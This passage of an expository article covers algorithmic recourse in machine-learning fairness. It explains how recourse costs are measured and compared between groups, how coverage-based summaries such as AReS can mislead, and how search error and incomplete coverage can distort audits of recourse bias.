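# Recourse costs as evidence of discrimination: cost gaps between groups, coverage-based summaries and misleading audits

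## Recourse, its cost and its coverage

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine learning models to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a service. When a model rejects someone, *recourse* is a change to that person's features (the facts the model takes as input) that would make the model accept them. Some people have no recourse, and others would need to make changes that are barely within their reach. Researchers have proposed comparing how difficult recourse is for different groups, such as women and men, to find bias that acceptance rates do not reveal.

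### One rejected applicant

A hypothetical applicant earns $40,000 a year and has $4,000 in savings. The lender's model adds her income to twice her savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores 60 or more. She scores 48, so the model rejects her.

A model that sorts every case into one of two classes is a *classifier*. Its *decision boundary* is the line between the classes, here the combinations of income and savings that score exactly 60. With more features the boundary becomes a surface, and with a more complicated model it may curve, but the task is still to measure how far she is from the other side.

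An *action* is a specified set of feature changes, such as "save $6,000 more". Applying this action to her record produces a *counterfactual*, a hypothetical applicant with the same income and $10,000 in savings, who scores 60 and gets the loan. Lenders could use counterfactuals to explain rejections. In *CERTIFAI*, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) give the example of telling a borrower that $5,000 more income and 30 more points of credit score would have secured the loan. Such an explanation tells her what record would have been approved, but not how to achieve it. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) therefore distinguishes explanations from recommended actions, noting that a recommended action implies an explanation, but not the reverse.

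Some changes are out of the question. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore give each person a set of permitted actions. Nobody can become younger. A person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one, and marital status is something a lender should not ask anyone to change. With the permitted changes fixed, the *minimum recourse cost* of a person with features $x$ is

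$$r(x) = \min_{x'} \ \text{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{over permitted } x' \text{ that the model accepts.}$$

The *cost function*, $\text{cost}(x, x')$, assigns a number to the difficulty of moving from $x$ to $x'$. If the model accepts none of the permitted $x'$, the person has no recourse, so there is no cost to minimize. Ustun and colleagues count such people separately, while *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) assigns them a fixed maximum cost.

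### Three ways to price the same change

Suppose the auditor permits the applicant three actions: save $6,000 more, earn $12,000 more, or earn $2,400 more and save $4,800 more. Each would bring her score to exactly 60. The cost function determines which action has the lowest cost.

*Straight-line distance* treats each feature as an axis and measures from the old point to the new one. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) uses it in explaining a model's behavior toward whole groups. For the mixed action, the distance is $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 4.8^2} \approx 5.4$, which is the shortest distance from her position to the boundary.

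*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) counts *bins moved* by dividing each numerical feature into bands and adding 1 for every step from one band to the next. Suppose the income bands are $10,000 wide and the savings bands are $2,000 wide.

A *percentile shift* measures how far a change in a feature would move the person up the population's ranking on that feature. Ustun and colleagues define the cost of an action as the largest shift among the features that change. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that every permitted action that works moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Suppose that incomes bunch around $40,000, so that the applicant is at the 45th percentile and would reach the 57th with $42,400 and the 91st with $52,000. Savings are more spread out, so that she is at the 50th percentile and would reach the 58th with $8,800 and the 60th with $10,000.

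| Action | Straight-line distance (thousands of dollars) | Bins moved | Largest percentile shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save $6,000 more | 6.0 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Earn $12,000 more | 12.0 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Earn $2,400 more and save $4,800 more | 5.4 | 2 | 0.12 |

Each column has a different lowest-cost action and its own weakness. Straight-line distance depends on the units. If savings are measured in hundreds of dollars and income still in thousands, the $12,000 raise becomes the lowest-cost action. The bin count gives the $2,400 raise a cost of zero because the raise stays inside one income band. Ustun and colleagues prefer percentile shifts partly because they do not depend on units, but the default version treats a percentile of income as exactly as hard to gain as a percentile of savings. The researchers also offer a version that assigns higher costs near the top of the ranking, reasoning that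 going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is harder than going from the 50th to the 55th.

An auditor can also weight the features. Rawal and Lakkaraju propose repeatedly asking experts which of two features is harder to change, then inferring a cost for each feature from the answers. In their own experiments, they had no experts to ask and drew the comparisons at random. Reported costs are therefore often conventions, only loosely tied to anyone's actual effort. For this reason, Kavouras and colleagues define some fairness measures that need no cost function and are based on how many people an action helps.

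### Acceptance rate, coverage and cost

A comparison between groups can use three quantities. One is the *acceptance rate*, the share of a whole group that the model accepts. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's and treat a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as acceptable, a convention based on the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines.

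*Coverage* is the share of a group's rejected members, not of the whole group, for whom the listed or searched actions would get them accepted. It depends on which actions the auditor tried, and it doesn't measure how hard those actions are. If a list works for 90% of rejected women and 90% of rejected men, coverage is equal even if the women must save for ten years and the men for one.

*Mean recourse cost* is the average cost among a group's rejected members, ideally the average of $r(x)$.

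*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two groups whose incomes are normally distributed around the same average, set to zero for convenience. The standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. A credit card issuer approves everyone with an income above zero, and the cost of recourse is the rise in income that a rejected person needs. In a group with standard deviation $\sigma$, rejected people fall short by an average of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$.

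| | Group with narrow spread of incomes | Group with wide spread of incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Coverage, with any rise in income permitted | 100% | 100% |
| Mean minimum recourse cost | 0.80 | 1.60 |

An auditor who looked only at the first two rows would find no difference between the groups, even though rejected members of one group need, on average, twice the increase that those in the other need. Coverage differs only once the auditor caps the cost. An increase of at most 1 is enough for 68% of the rejected people in the narrow group and 38% in the wide one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the opposite can also happen, with average costs matching while the model rejects far more of one group than of the other.

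### Recourse bias

*Recourse bias* is a difference between groups in minimum recourse cost. Ley and colleagues use the term this way: a model with higher recourse costs for subgroup A than for subgroup B has a recourse bias against A. Written with averages over the rejected members of each group, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{mean of } r(x) \text{ in A} \; - \; \text{mean of } r(x) \text{ in B},$$

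which comes to 0.80 in the income example. The word *minimum* matters. If a computer search returns an unnecessarily expensive action for some people, the difference in what it returned is a fact about the search as well as about the model.

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups* that this gap matters even if the decisions themselves are fair, because standard fairness measures apply at the point of decision, while recourse concerns what a person can do afterward. On their view, people should be able to act to improve their circumstances, and a decision that rests on facts they cannot change takes away that agency. Recourse is therefore worth having even where nobody suspects discrimination, and it makes sense to ask about it even where the decisions are unfair in other ways.

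This supports giving everyone recourse. Gupta and colleagues give a further reason to compare it between groups: a system could offer one group token recourse while covertly discriminating against it. They imagine a rejected small-business owner who is advised to double her net worth, while an applicant from another demographic group is told that an inexpensive course in money management would be enough. Both have recourse, so an auditor who only counts how many people have it would see no difference between them.

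Their paper also addresses the objection that equalizing recourse lowers the bar for the disadvantaged. They reply that this assumes the bar was set correctly, when its position may itself be evidence of structural disadvantage. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the bar *may* be in the wrong place. In the income example, the bar is right by construction, since the classifier predicts the true outcome perfectly. It also satisfies several standard criteria of fair prediction. The gap comes entirely from how far the poorer half of one group falls below the bar. Von Kügelgen and colleagues still regard the gap as a breach of equal opportunity, understood as a level playing field, but they suggest that subsidies or tax breaks for the group may sometimes be a better remedy than a different classifier. A cost gap can therefore exist even when the model makes no mistakes, and whether it amounts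 to wrongful discrimination is a further question.

A low recourse cost does not always benefit the borrower, either. Ustun and colleagues note that an action may harm a borrower who is likely to default if it wins approval without improving their ability to repay.

Recent evidence suggests that fair decisions do not guarantee fair recourse on real data, as well as in constructed examples. Cavus and Yardimci trained models on five datasets, four on credit and one on income, and applied standard techniques for making predictions fairer. One technique, reweighting, gives some training examples more influence than others. On Taiwanese credit data, with a logistic regression model, it raised women's acceptance rate among creditworthy applicants from 73% of men's to 91%. Across the whole study, however, the average gap in recourse distance against disadvantaged groups was larger with reweighting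 (0.0121) than without it (0.0076). Another technique, which resamples people near the decision boundary, improved acceptance ratios on the hardest datasets and also narrowed the gap in how many features people had to change. The distances are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and they come from at most 50 rejected people per group in each setting. They are also the costs that three search methods found, which may not be the lowest possible. The study is good evidence that making acceptance rates fairer does not reliably make recourse fairer, but weaker evidence about the size of any gap in minimum cost.

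### Origins and conflicting terms

Ustun and colleagues introduced the term *recourse* to machine learning, first in a 2018 workshop paper, along with a procedure for auditing a linear model by computing the lowest-cost permitted action for each rejected person. In 2019, Gupta and colleagues expressed the comparison between groups as a formula and trained classifiers to shrink the gap. Both methods start from individuals. Rawal and Lakkaraju wanted something a decision maker could read before putting a model into use, so in 2020 they introduced the *recourse summary*, a short list of if-then rules that describes recourse for a whole group. The topic is now one branch of a larger field. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews more than 300 publications and lists the cost of recourse and access to it under one of seven headings.

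Papers on recourse use the same terms for different quantities, so two papers can report a "burden" for the same model and group but mean different averages over different people. Sharma and colleagues define burden as a group's average distance to its counterfactuals, and Kavouras and colleagues also use it for mean cost. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, had already defined *social burden* as the average minimum cost over people who truly qualify, with those the model accepts counted as zero. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes another variant that includes the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom a model rejects. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, point out the conflict and follow Milli and colleagues' definition. They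 also compute a population-wide recourse cost, which averages over the whole group and counts accepted members as zero. The term "recourse" varies too. Gupta and colleagues use it for the distance itself, so a group with large recourse in their paper is badly off.

Papers also define "coverage" differently. Rawal and Lakkaraju count a rejected person as covered if some rule in the summary applies to them, whether or not following it would work, and they report the share for whom it does work as "recourse accuracy". Ley and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of people whose prediction changes, which Kavouras and colleagues call "effectiveness". Both Rawal and Lakkaraju and Ley and colleagues average cost only over the people for whom the recourse succeeds, so a summary that works for fewer people can have a lower average cost. If ten rejected people have minimum costs of 1 through 10,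 a list of actions that gets all ten accepted at minimum cost has an average cost of 5.5. A list that works only for the five nearest the boundary has an average cost of 3, because the average excludes the five people left without recourse.

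## Constructed examples in which coverage is equal and cost is not

A list of actions can work for every rejected person, so that the average cost includes everyone, and still mislead readers about which group finds recourse harder. Ley and colleagues built a small model in which this happens. Their example shows what readers miss when they see only the rules, as in Rawal and Lakkaraju's recourse summaries.

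### How AReS builds a summary

Rawal and Lakkaraju call their method AReS, for Actionable Recourse Summaries. It is still a standard baseline, and *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, includes it.

Every AReS rule has an if-if-then form. The outer "if" picks out a subgroup, such as women. The inner "if" describes the current state of some of its members, such as having no job and no guarantor, and the "then" gives the state they need to reach. The inner "if" and the "then" must use the same features, and the value of at least one feature must differ between them.

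AReS first collects combinations of feature values that often occur together, which in the original experiments meant in at least 1% of records. It pairs these combinations to form candidate rules, sometimes thousands of them. It then searches for a small set of rules with a high score, which is calculated from four quantities. The original experiments limited the set to 20 rules and 10 subgroups.

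| Term | What it measures | Added up over |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect recourse | Rejected people who would follow a rule and still be rejected | People |
| Cover | Rejected people to whom at least one rule applies | People |
| Feature cost | Difficulty of the features that change | Rules |
| Feature change | Number of bands or categories moved | Rules |

Leaving out constants, AReS looks for the set of rules that maximizes

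$$\lambda_2\,\text{cover} - \lambda_1\,\text{incorrect recourse} - \lambda_3\,\text{feature cost} - \lambda_4\,\text{feature change},$$

where the user can choose the weights $\lambda$. Cost is therefore part of the method from the start, and it appears twice. Feature cost reflects that some features are harder to change than others, and feature change that a $50,000 raise is harder to get than a $5,000 one. One of the conference reviewers of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper wondered why it needed both.

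The last column of the table matters more for comparing groups. Both cost terms count each rule once, so a rule with three changes adds the same amount to the total whether it applies to ten people or ten thousand. Rawal and Lakkaraju also didn't use cost directly to set the weights. They lowered each weight in turn until the rules covered too few people, overlapped too often or failed too often. When Ley and colleagues tested their own version of AReS, they set the cost weights to zero because the method was taking too long to reach enough people.

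The reader of a recourse summary sees only the rules. For a neural network trained on German credit data, Rawal and Lakkaraju present a summary of six rules, two for each of three subgroups. Under one rule, unmarried women without a house would get married and own a house. The rules change one or two features for women and for men who are not foreign workers, and two or three for men who are foreign workers.

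Suppose that every changed feature costs 1 and that each rejected person can use one of the rules. Foreign men then need at least two changes on average and other men at most two, so the list is enough to rank these two groups. It isn't enough to rank women against men who are not foreign workers, because either group could have the higher average depending on how many people need each rule, which the list does not include.

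Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that a summary may hide real biases or show nonexistent ones, and they recommend using it to decide where to look more closely, rather than as proof of unfairness. They also advise printing each rule's accuracy next to the rule. Readers would then know how often the rule works, but not how many people depend on it.

### Black Box 1

Ley and colleagues built a decision tree, a model that reaches its decision through a series of questions about the person, and called it Black Box 1. It uses sex, employment, property, savings and healthcare, and each change from "no" to "yes" costs 1.

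| Group | Present state | Change needed | Cost | Share of the group's rejected members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | No job or property | Gain both | 2 | 90% |
| Men | No healthcare | Gain healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | No job, property or savings | Gain all three | 3 | 10% |
| Women | No healthcare | Gain healthcare | 1 | 90% |

Coverage is 100% for both groups. The mean costs are

$$\text{men: } 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9, \qquad \text{women: } 0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2.$$

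Rejected men have to make over 50% more changes on average than rejected women, because most of the men need the longer rule and most of the women need the shorter one. Without the last two columns, the rules look harsher on women, since one rule is the same for both sexes and the other adds savings to what a woman needs. Ley and colleagues describe the tree as having a model bias against women and a recourse bias against men. None of the eight people in their experiment who saw the rules without costs or shares described the recourse bias correctly.

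The AReS objective does not account for how many people need each rule, and the display does not show it to the reader. If 90% of rejected women needed the three-change rule instead of 10%, their mean cost would rise from 1.2 to 2.8, but all four terms of the objective would stay the same. The display, at least, is easy to fix, because anyone who can compute cover can also count the people who need each rule and print the shares.

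How lopsided do the shares have to be? Let $p$ be the share of rejected men who need only healthcare, and $q$ the share of rejected women who do. The means are $2 - p$ for men and $3 - 2q$ for women, so the gap is

$$\text{men} - \text{women} = 2q - p - 1.$$

If the shares are equal, women have the higher average unless everyone needs only healthcare, in which case the averages are equal. Men have the higher average when $q$ is greater than $(1+p)/2$. In Black Box 1, $p$ is 10%, so $q$ would have to be more than 55% of rejected women.

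Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on a bail model they had constructed, which required two changes from every rejected defendant who was not Caucasian and one change from every rejected Caucasian defendant. The mean numbers of changes are 2 and 1 however people are spread across the rules, so a reader can compare the groups' average costs correctly by counting the changes in each rule. AReS recovered this model exactly. A reviewer of their paper doubted that the test was fair, because the planted bias had nearly the same form as the summaries that AReS produces. The test was also easy because the same group faced the harsher rules and the higher average cost.

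### How the apparent victim changes

The mean is only one way to summarize the costs in Black Box 1. An auditor might instead treat changes above a certain cost as unrealistic, perhaps because nobody could complete them before the next application deadline, and check who has recourse within that cap.

| Cost cap | Men with recourse | Women with recourse | Worse off | Mean cost among those with recourse (men, women) |
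|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | Men | 1.0, 1.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 90% | Women | 1.9, 1.0 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | Neither | 1.9, 1.2 |

At a cap of 1, the model appears to disadvantage men heavily. At 2, it appears to disadvantage women, because one woman in ten has no way to be accepted within the cap, while every man does. At 3, the difference in coverage disappears. An audit of the same tree and the same people can therefore reach three different findings depending on the cap.

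The averages in the last column leave out anyone without recourse within the cap, so at a cap of 1 they are equal even though the men's average excludes nine out of ten men.

The table also shows why the overall mean is higher for men. When costs are whole numbers, the mean is the sum, over caps of 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the share of people who still have no recourse. This is $1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9$ for men and $1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$ for women. Men are 80 percentage points behind at a cap of 1 and women are 10 points behind at a cap of 2, so the larger gap outweighs the smaller one and the means differ by 0.7. An auditor could reasonably object to this weighting if they think a few people facing a very hard task matter more than many facing a moderate one. Kavouras and colleagues give an example in which, because of one employee's unusually high cost, one racial group is worse off by the mean and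 the other is worse off at a cap of 2.

Changing the cost of getting healthcare can also reverse the result. In Black Box 1, getting healthcare costs the same as getting a job. If healthcare costs $h$ and everything else still costs 1, the mean cost is $1.8 + 0.1h$ for men and $0.3 + 0.9h$ for women. The means are equal at $h = 1.875$, and above that women have the higher mean. The direction of the recourse bias therefore depends on a convention for assigning costs, even though every cost in the example is exact.

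Finally, the population-wide recourse cost of Barrainkua and colleagues requires acceptance rates, which the example does not include. Suppose the tree rejects 30% of men and 50% of women. The average cost across everyone in each group, counting accepted people as zero, is then 0.57 for men and 0.60 for women. Women's average is higher whenever their rejection rate is more than about 1.58 times men's.

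### Biased rules and biased costs

Black Box 1 has both a *biased rule*, which requires more of one group than of another when their records are otherwise the same, and a *biased cost distribution*, which means recourse bias, whatever its cause. An auditor can separate the two by checking what each group's members would have to do under the other group's rules. Suppose the men who lack a job and property also lack savings, so the women's three-change rule would apply to them.

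| Mean cost | Under the men's rules | Under the women's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Records of rejected men | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Records of rejected women | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Recourse costs are higher under the women's rules for both sets of records, and this difference is the bias in the rule. Costs are also higher for the men's records under both sets of rules, because more of the men lack a job and property. The actual gap compares the top left of the table with the bottom right, so it combines the effect of the rules with the effect of the records.

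Economists use the same approach, called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps between men and women. It splits a gap between two averages into a part due to differences in people's characteristics and a part due to differences in how those characteristics translate into outcomes. The size of each part depends on whether the analyst uses the women's or the men's rules to compare the records. With the women's rules, the records add 1.6 to men's relative cost and the rules subtract 0.9. With the men's rules, the records add 0.8 and the rules subtract 0.1. The net gap is 0.7 either way, but the estimated bias in the rules is nine times as large with the women's rules as with the men's.

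In other data, the choice of reference group can change even the direction of the result. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied deaths among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates. The death rate in their sample was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference group, the same differences appeared to lower men's risk slightly, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers recommend always reporting both versions. In Black Box 1 the direction is the same with either reference group, because the women's rules never give a lower cost than the men's, and a missing job and property cost more than missing healthcare under both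 sets of rules. It could change if a model were harsher on women with some records and more lenient on women with others.

### Which bias counts as discrimination

Which group Black Box 1 disadvantages depends on which published definition is used. Ustun and colleagues speak of a disparity in recourse when comparable people have been denied a loan and those in one group could get it by making easier changes. A man with healthcare but no job, property or savings needs two changes, while a woman in the same position needs three, so the disparity is against women. Gupta and colleagues compare the average costs of each group's rejected members, and on that definition the disparity is against men.

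The case for calling the rule discriminatory is stronger. The woman has to do everything the man does and also acquire savings, only because she is a woman. That is harder under any cost function in which an extra change adds to the cost, whereas the finding that men are worse off depends on the price of healthcare. The lender could also remove the extra requirement without changing anything about the applicants.

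Removing the extra requirement would widen the gap in mean cost. Women's average would fall from 1.2 to 1.1 while men's stayed at 1.9, so an auditor who tracked only the gap would conclude that the repair had made the tree less fair. An auditor comparing means can also miss a biased rule. If 55% of rejected women needed only healthcare, instead of 90%, both groups would average 1.9 and the tree would pass the audit with the extra requirement still in place.

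Comparing identical records also has a serious weakness. Any model that ignores sex passes, because two people with the same record get the same decision and the same options. Ustun and colleagues compared men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk, which is looser than requiring identical records, and found that the cost of recourse can differ even when the model ignores gender. In the example by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the credit card issuer applies a single income threshold to everyone, and one group still has to make up twice the shortfall. A lender that wanted to exclude women could pass the identical-records comparison by dropping sex from the model and requiring something that few women have, but comparing costs could expose this.

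The rules of Black Box 1 also do not explicitly cover a woman who has healthcare and savings but no job or property. A man with the same record falls under the men's two-change rule, but the women's rule covers only women who also lack savings. If the four rules describe every rejection, the tree accepts the woman. It is then harsher on women among applicants who lack a job, property and savings, and harsher on men among those who have savings.

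The extra savings requirement can therefore fairly be called discrimination against women who lack all three. Men's higher average cost is a real burden if the assigned costs are right. But the costs can't establish whether that burden is wrongful, which depends on why the tree requires a job and property and whether they are relevant to the decision.

### Possibility and frequency

Like the income example, Black Box 1 disproves the claim that groups with equal coverage must have equal costs. It also disproves the claim that the group with the harsher-looking rules must have the higher average cost. Both are general claims, so one counterexample is enough to disprove them, and data from real lenders could not reinstate them.

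The example doesn't depend on finely tuned numbers, since men have the higher average in a quarter of all possible combinations of $p$ and $q$. That figure doesn't measure how often real models behave this way, because the shares in real populations are not drawn at random. Ley and colleagues chose the 90% and 10% to make the conflict clear. They also chose a tree that treats the sexes differently by design, which many lenders' models may not do.

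Measuring how common such gaps are requires models trained on real data. Cavus and Yardimci studied credit and income models and found a working counterfactual for every rejected person they sampled, in both groups. They still measured gaps in effort between the groups, though the size of the gaps varied with the search method.

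## How costs above the minimum create or hide a gap between groups

The minimum recourse cost depends only on the model, the people, the cost function and the permitted actions, so differences in it cannot explain why the gaps that Cavus and Yardimci measured varied with the search method. The gaps varied because the searches differed in how far they overshot the minimum and for which people.

### The error identity

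Let $c_i$ be the cost of the action that a search finds for rejected person $i$, and $r_i$ that person's minimum cost. The *search error* is $e_i = c_i - r_i$. It is never negative, provided that both costs use the same cost function and permitted actions. If the search finds an action for everyone, averaging within groups A and B and subtracting gives

$$\underbrace{\bar c_A - \bar c_B}_{\text{measured gap}} = \underbrace{\bar r_A - \bar r_B}_{\text{true gap}} + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B).$$

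The measured gap between two groups is the true gap plus the difference in their mean search errors. A search can therefore overstate every cost and still get the gap right, provided its mean error is the same for both groups. In Black Box 1, the true mean costs are 1.9 for rejected men and 1.2 for rejected women, a gap of 0.7. A larger mean error for men would widen the measured gap, while a larger mean error for women would narrow or even reverse it.

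| Search error | Men | Women | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 added to every cost | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.41 |
| Every cost doubled | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 added for men, 1.0 for women | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.91 |

If measured costs exceed the minimum by the same amount in both groups, the measured gap equals the true gap. If they exceed it by the same percentage, the ratio between the groups' costs is unchanged, but the gap widens in the same direction because the group with higher minimum costs has larger errors. When the errors differ between groups in other ways, the measured gap can take any value, whatever the true gap is. It reverses direction if the error for the group with lower minimum costs exceeds the other group's error by more than the true gap.

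### Four misleading comparisons

Ley and colleagues sketch four situations in which an auditor reaches the wrong conclusion about recourse bias, two caused by search error and two by incomplete coverage. Their diagram has no numbers, so the costs below are illustrative.

| What goes wrong | True mean costs (A, B) | Reported mean costs (A, B) | Auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error is larger in B | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.2, 3.0 | B is worse off |
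| Search error is larger in A | 2.0, 3.0 | 3.1, 3.1 | No gap |
| Half of B is not covered | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 1.0 | A is worse off |
| Half of B is not covered | 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0, 2.0 | No gap |

In the third row, the minimum cost is 1 for half of group B and 3 for the other half. The search finds the cheapest action for everyone in group A but only for the half of B at 1, so B's average leaves out the people at 3. In the fourth row, B's minimum costs are 2 and 4, and leaving out the people at 4 hides a real gap.

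An auditor who checked coverage would notice that it was 100% in one group and 50% in the other. But reported mean costs can mislead even when coverage is equal. Suppose group A has five people with a minimum cost of 1 and five with a minimum cost of 5, while all ten people in group B have a minimum cost of 2. A method that covers only the half of each group with the lowest minimum costs reports a mean of 1 for A and 2 for B, so B appears worse off. Across all ten people in each group, the mean minimum cost is 3 for A and 2 for B, so A is actually worse off.

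The method made no search error for anyone it covered, so the mistake comes entirely from selection. When some people are missing, the identity needs another term:

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B) + (s_A - s_B),$$

where the errors are now averages over covered people, and $s$ is the mean minimum cost of a group's covered members minus that of all its rejected members. Here $s_A = 1 - 3 = -2$ and $s_B = 0$, which turns a true gap of 1 into a measured gap of −1. If the method covers more people, always starting with the cheapest, the direction stays wrong until it reaches seven of the ten people in each group.

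Ley and colleagues conclude that reliable comparisons require maximum coverage and minimum cost. That standard is sufficient but stricter than the identity requires, because equal mean errors cancel. However, an auditor who doesn't know the minimum costs usually cannot tell whether the errors cancel.

### Why search error can differ between groups

Search errors can be large. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) compared a fast search method called Feature Tweaking with exact minimum costs. On the six datasets where it produced usable results, its total cost was between 1.4 and 31.7 times the minimum. They conclude that such methods are sensitive to "the subject or subject group". Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, also warn that uneven errors can introduce or amplify unfairness. But neither paper reports errors by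 demographic group, so the argument that errors differ between groups is based mainly on how the searches work.

Sparse data is one reason to expect a difference. Some methods find the nearest accepted person in the data and recommend matching that person's features. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with at least $10,000 in savings, and a rejected man and a rejected woman each have $8,000. The search keeps sex fixed, so it compares each applicant only with accepted people of the same sex. If few women have applied, the nearest accepted man might have $10,200 and the nearest accepted woman $13,000. The measured costs are then $2,200 for the man and $5,000 for the woman, although both need only $2,000. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that searches tied to observed records penalize groups with little data in this way.

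The extra $2,800 is a search error only if the auditor permits records unlike those of anyone in the data. An auditor might reasonably exclude such records, since a model's decisions about very unusual records can be arbitrary. Parmentier and Vidal tested a rule that excluded counterfactuals that would look unusual among accepted people. On credit card default data, the rule raised the exact minimum cost from 0.03 to 0.56. Both figures are correct minimums, but for different sets of permitted changes.

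*Coarse bins* can create a gap by rounding. Suppose a search divides savings into $5,000 bands and can only recommend the bottom of a band. Everyone starts with $8,000, and the model requires $10,000 from women and $11,000 from men. The search finds the correct cost for women, $2,000. For men it has to recommend $15,000, so it finds a cost of $7,000 instead of $3,000, and the true gap of $1,000 becomes $5,000. Narrower bands reduce the error, but Ley and colleagues found that using them made the search for rules much slower.

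A method that recommends one shared action for a whole group has to make that action large enough for the person farthest from acceptance, so everyone is assigned that person's cost. If minimum costs are 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 2, 2 and 2 in another, the shared actions cost 3 and 2. Both groups have a mean minimum of 2, so the apparent gap reflects only the wider spread of costs in the first group. Ley and colleagues' method, GLOBE-CE, reduces this error by giving a group one direction of change and letting each person go only as far as they need. A single direction is guaranteed to be the lowest-cost one for everyone only when the decision boundary is flat. If the boundary curves, people in different places have different shortest routes across it, and the error is likely to be larger in a group that is more spread out.

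When the boundary is curved, *local search*, which starts from a person's record and moves in small steps toward acceptance, can also stop at one part of the boundary while a nearer part lies in another direction. If the boundary is nearly flat around most men's records and folded around most women's, the errors will tend to be larger for women. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a developer could exploit such weaknesses by building a model for which ordinary search finds similar costs for two groups whose true costs differ.

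### Bounds on the gap

An auditor can deal with search error without knowing every minimum cost exactly. Suppose the mean minimum cost is between $L_A$ and $U_A$ in group A and between $L_B$ and $U_B$ in group B. The gap is smallest when A's mean is as low as possible and B's as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case, so

$$L_A - U_B \ \le \ \text{true gap} \ \le \ U_A - L_B.$$

The direction of the gap is certain only if this range excludes zero, which means that the two groups' ranges do not overlap.

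Any action that works gives an upper bound on the minimum cost, but ordinary search gives no lower bound except zero. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the upper bounds for groups A and B, the gap in minimum cost (A minus B) can lie anywhere from $-U_B$ to $U_A$. This range always includes zero, so the costs found by search cannot on their own prove which group is worse off, however large the measured gap.

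The example in which search error hid a gap shows why lower bounds are useful. The two groups' true mean costs were 2.0 and 3.0, but the search reported 3.1 for both.

| Information available | Mean in A | Mean in B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found costs only | 0 to 3.1 | 0 to 3.1 | −3.1 to 3.1 |
| Loose bounds | 1.5 to 2.4 | 2.2 to 3.1 | −1.6 to 0.2 |
| Tighter bounds | 1.9 to 2.2 | 2.7 to 3.1 | −1.2 to −0.5 |

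With the tighter bounds, the auditor knows that B is worse off by at least 0.5 and can stop without knowing any exact cost.

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) use a binary search to obtain both bounds in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*. A logic solver checks whether any permitted counterfactual lies within a given distance of the person. That distance is an upper bound on the minimum if one does, and a lower bound if the solver proves that none does. Each answer halves the remaining range, so on a scale from 0 to 1, ten answers locate the minimum to within about 0.001.

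A person without a known action may have no recourse at all, so their cost has no upper bound, and neither does the mean of any group that includes them. A lower bound can still be enough to show a gap. In the selection example, suppose the auditor finds actions costing 2 for everyone in B and proves that recourse would cost each of the five uncovered people in A at least 4. Group A's mean is then at least 2.5 and B's is at most 2, so A is worse off by at least 0.5. These bounds apply to the people in the audit. If those people are a sample from a larger population, sampling error widens the range.

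*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from image classification on how often an auditor would get the direction of a gap right by comparing upper bounds alone. The researchers examined whether some groups of images lie closer to a decision boundary than others, which would make their classifications easier to disrupt. They used a simple model for which they could calculate the distances exactly, and compared each of 151 groups with the remaining images, first using exact distances and then approximations. Two search methods that produce upper bounds each got the direction right for 125 groups, or 83%. A method that produces lower bounds got it right for 101, or 67%, although it calculates them for a modified version of the model.

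The percentages may not apply to lending, because most of these groups were categories of image, such as types of object, and distances between images are not recourse costs. But they show that errors can reverse a comparison even when the model is simple. On more complex neural networks, where exact distances were not available, the two search methods agreed in 94% of comparisons. That agreement is weak evidence that either was right, because similar methods can make similar errors.

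### Models for which exact or certified costs are available

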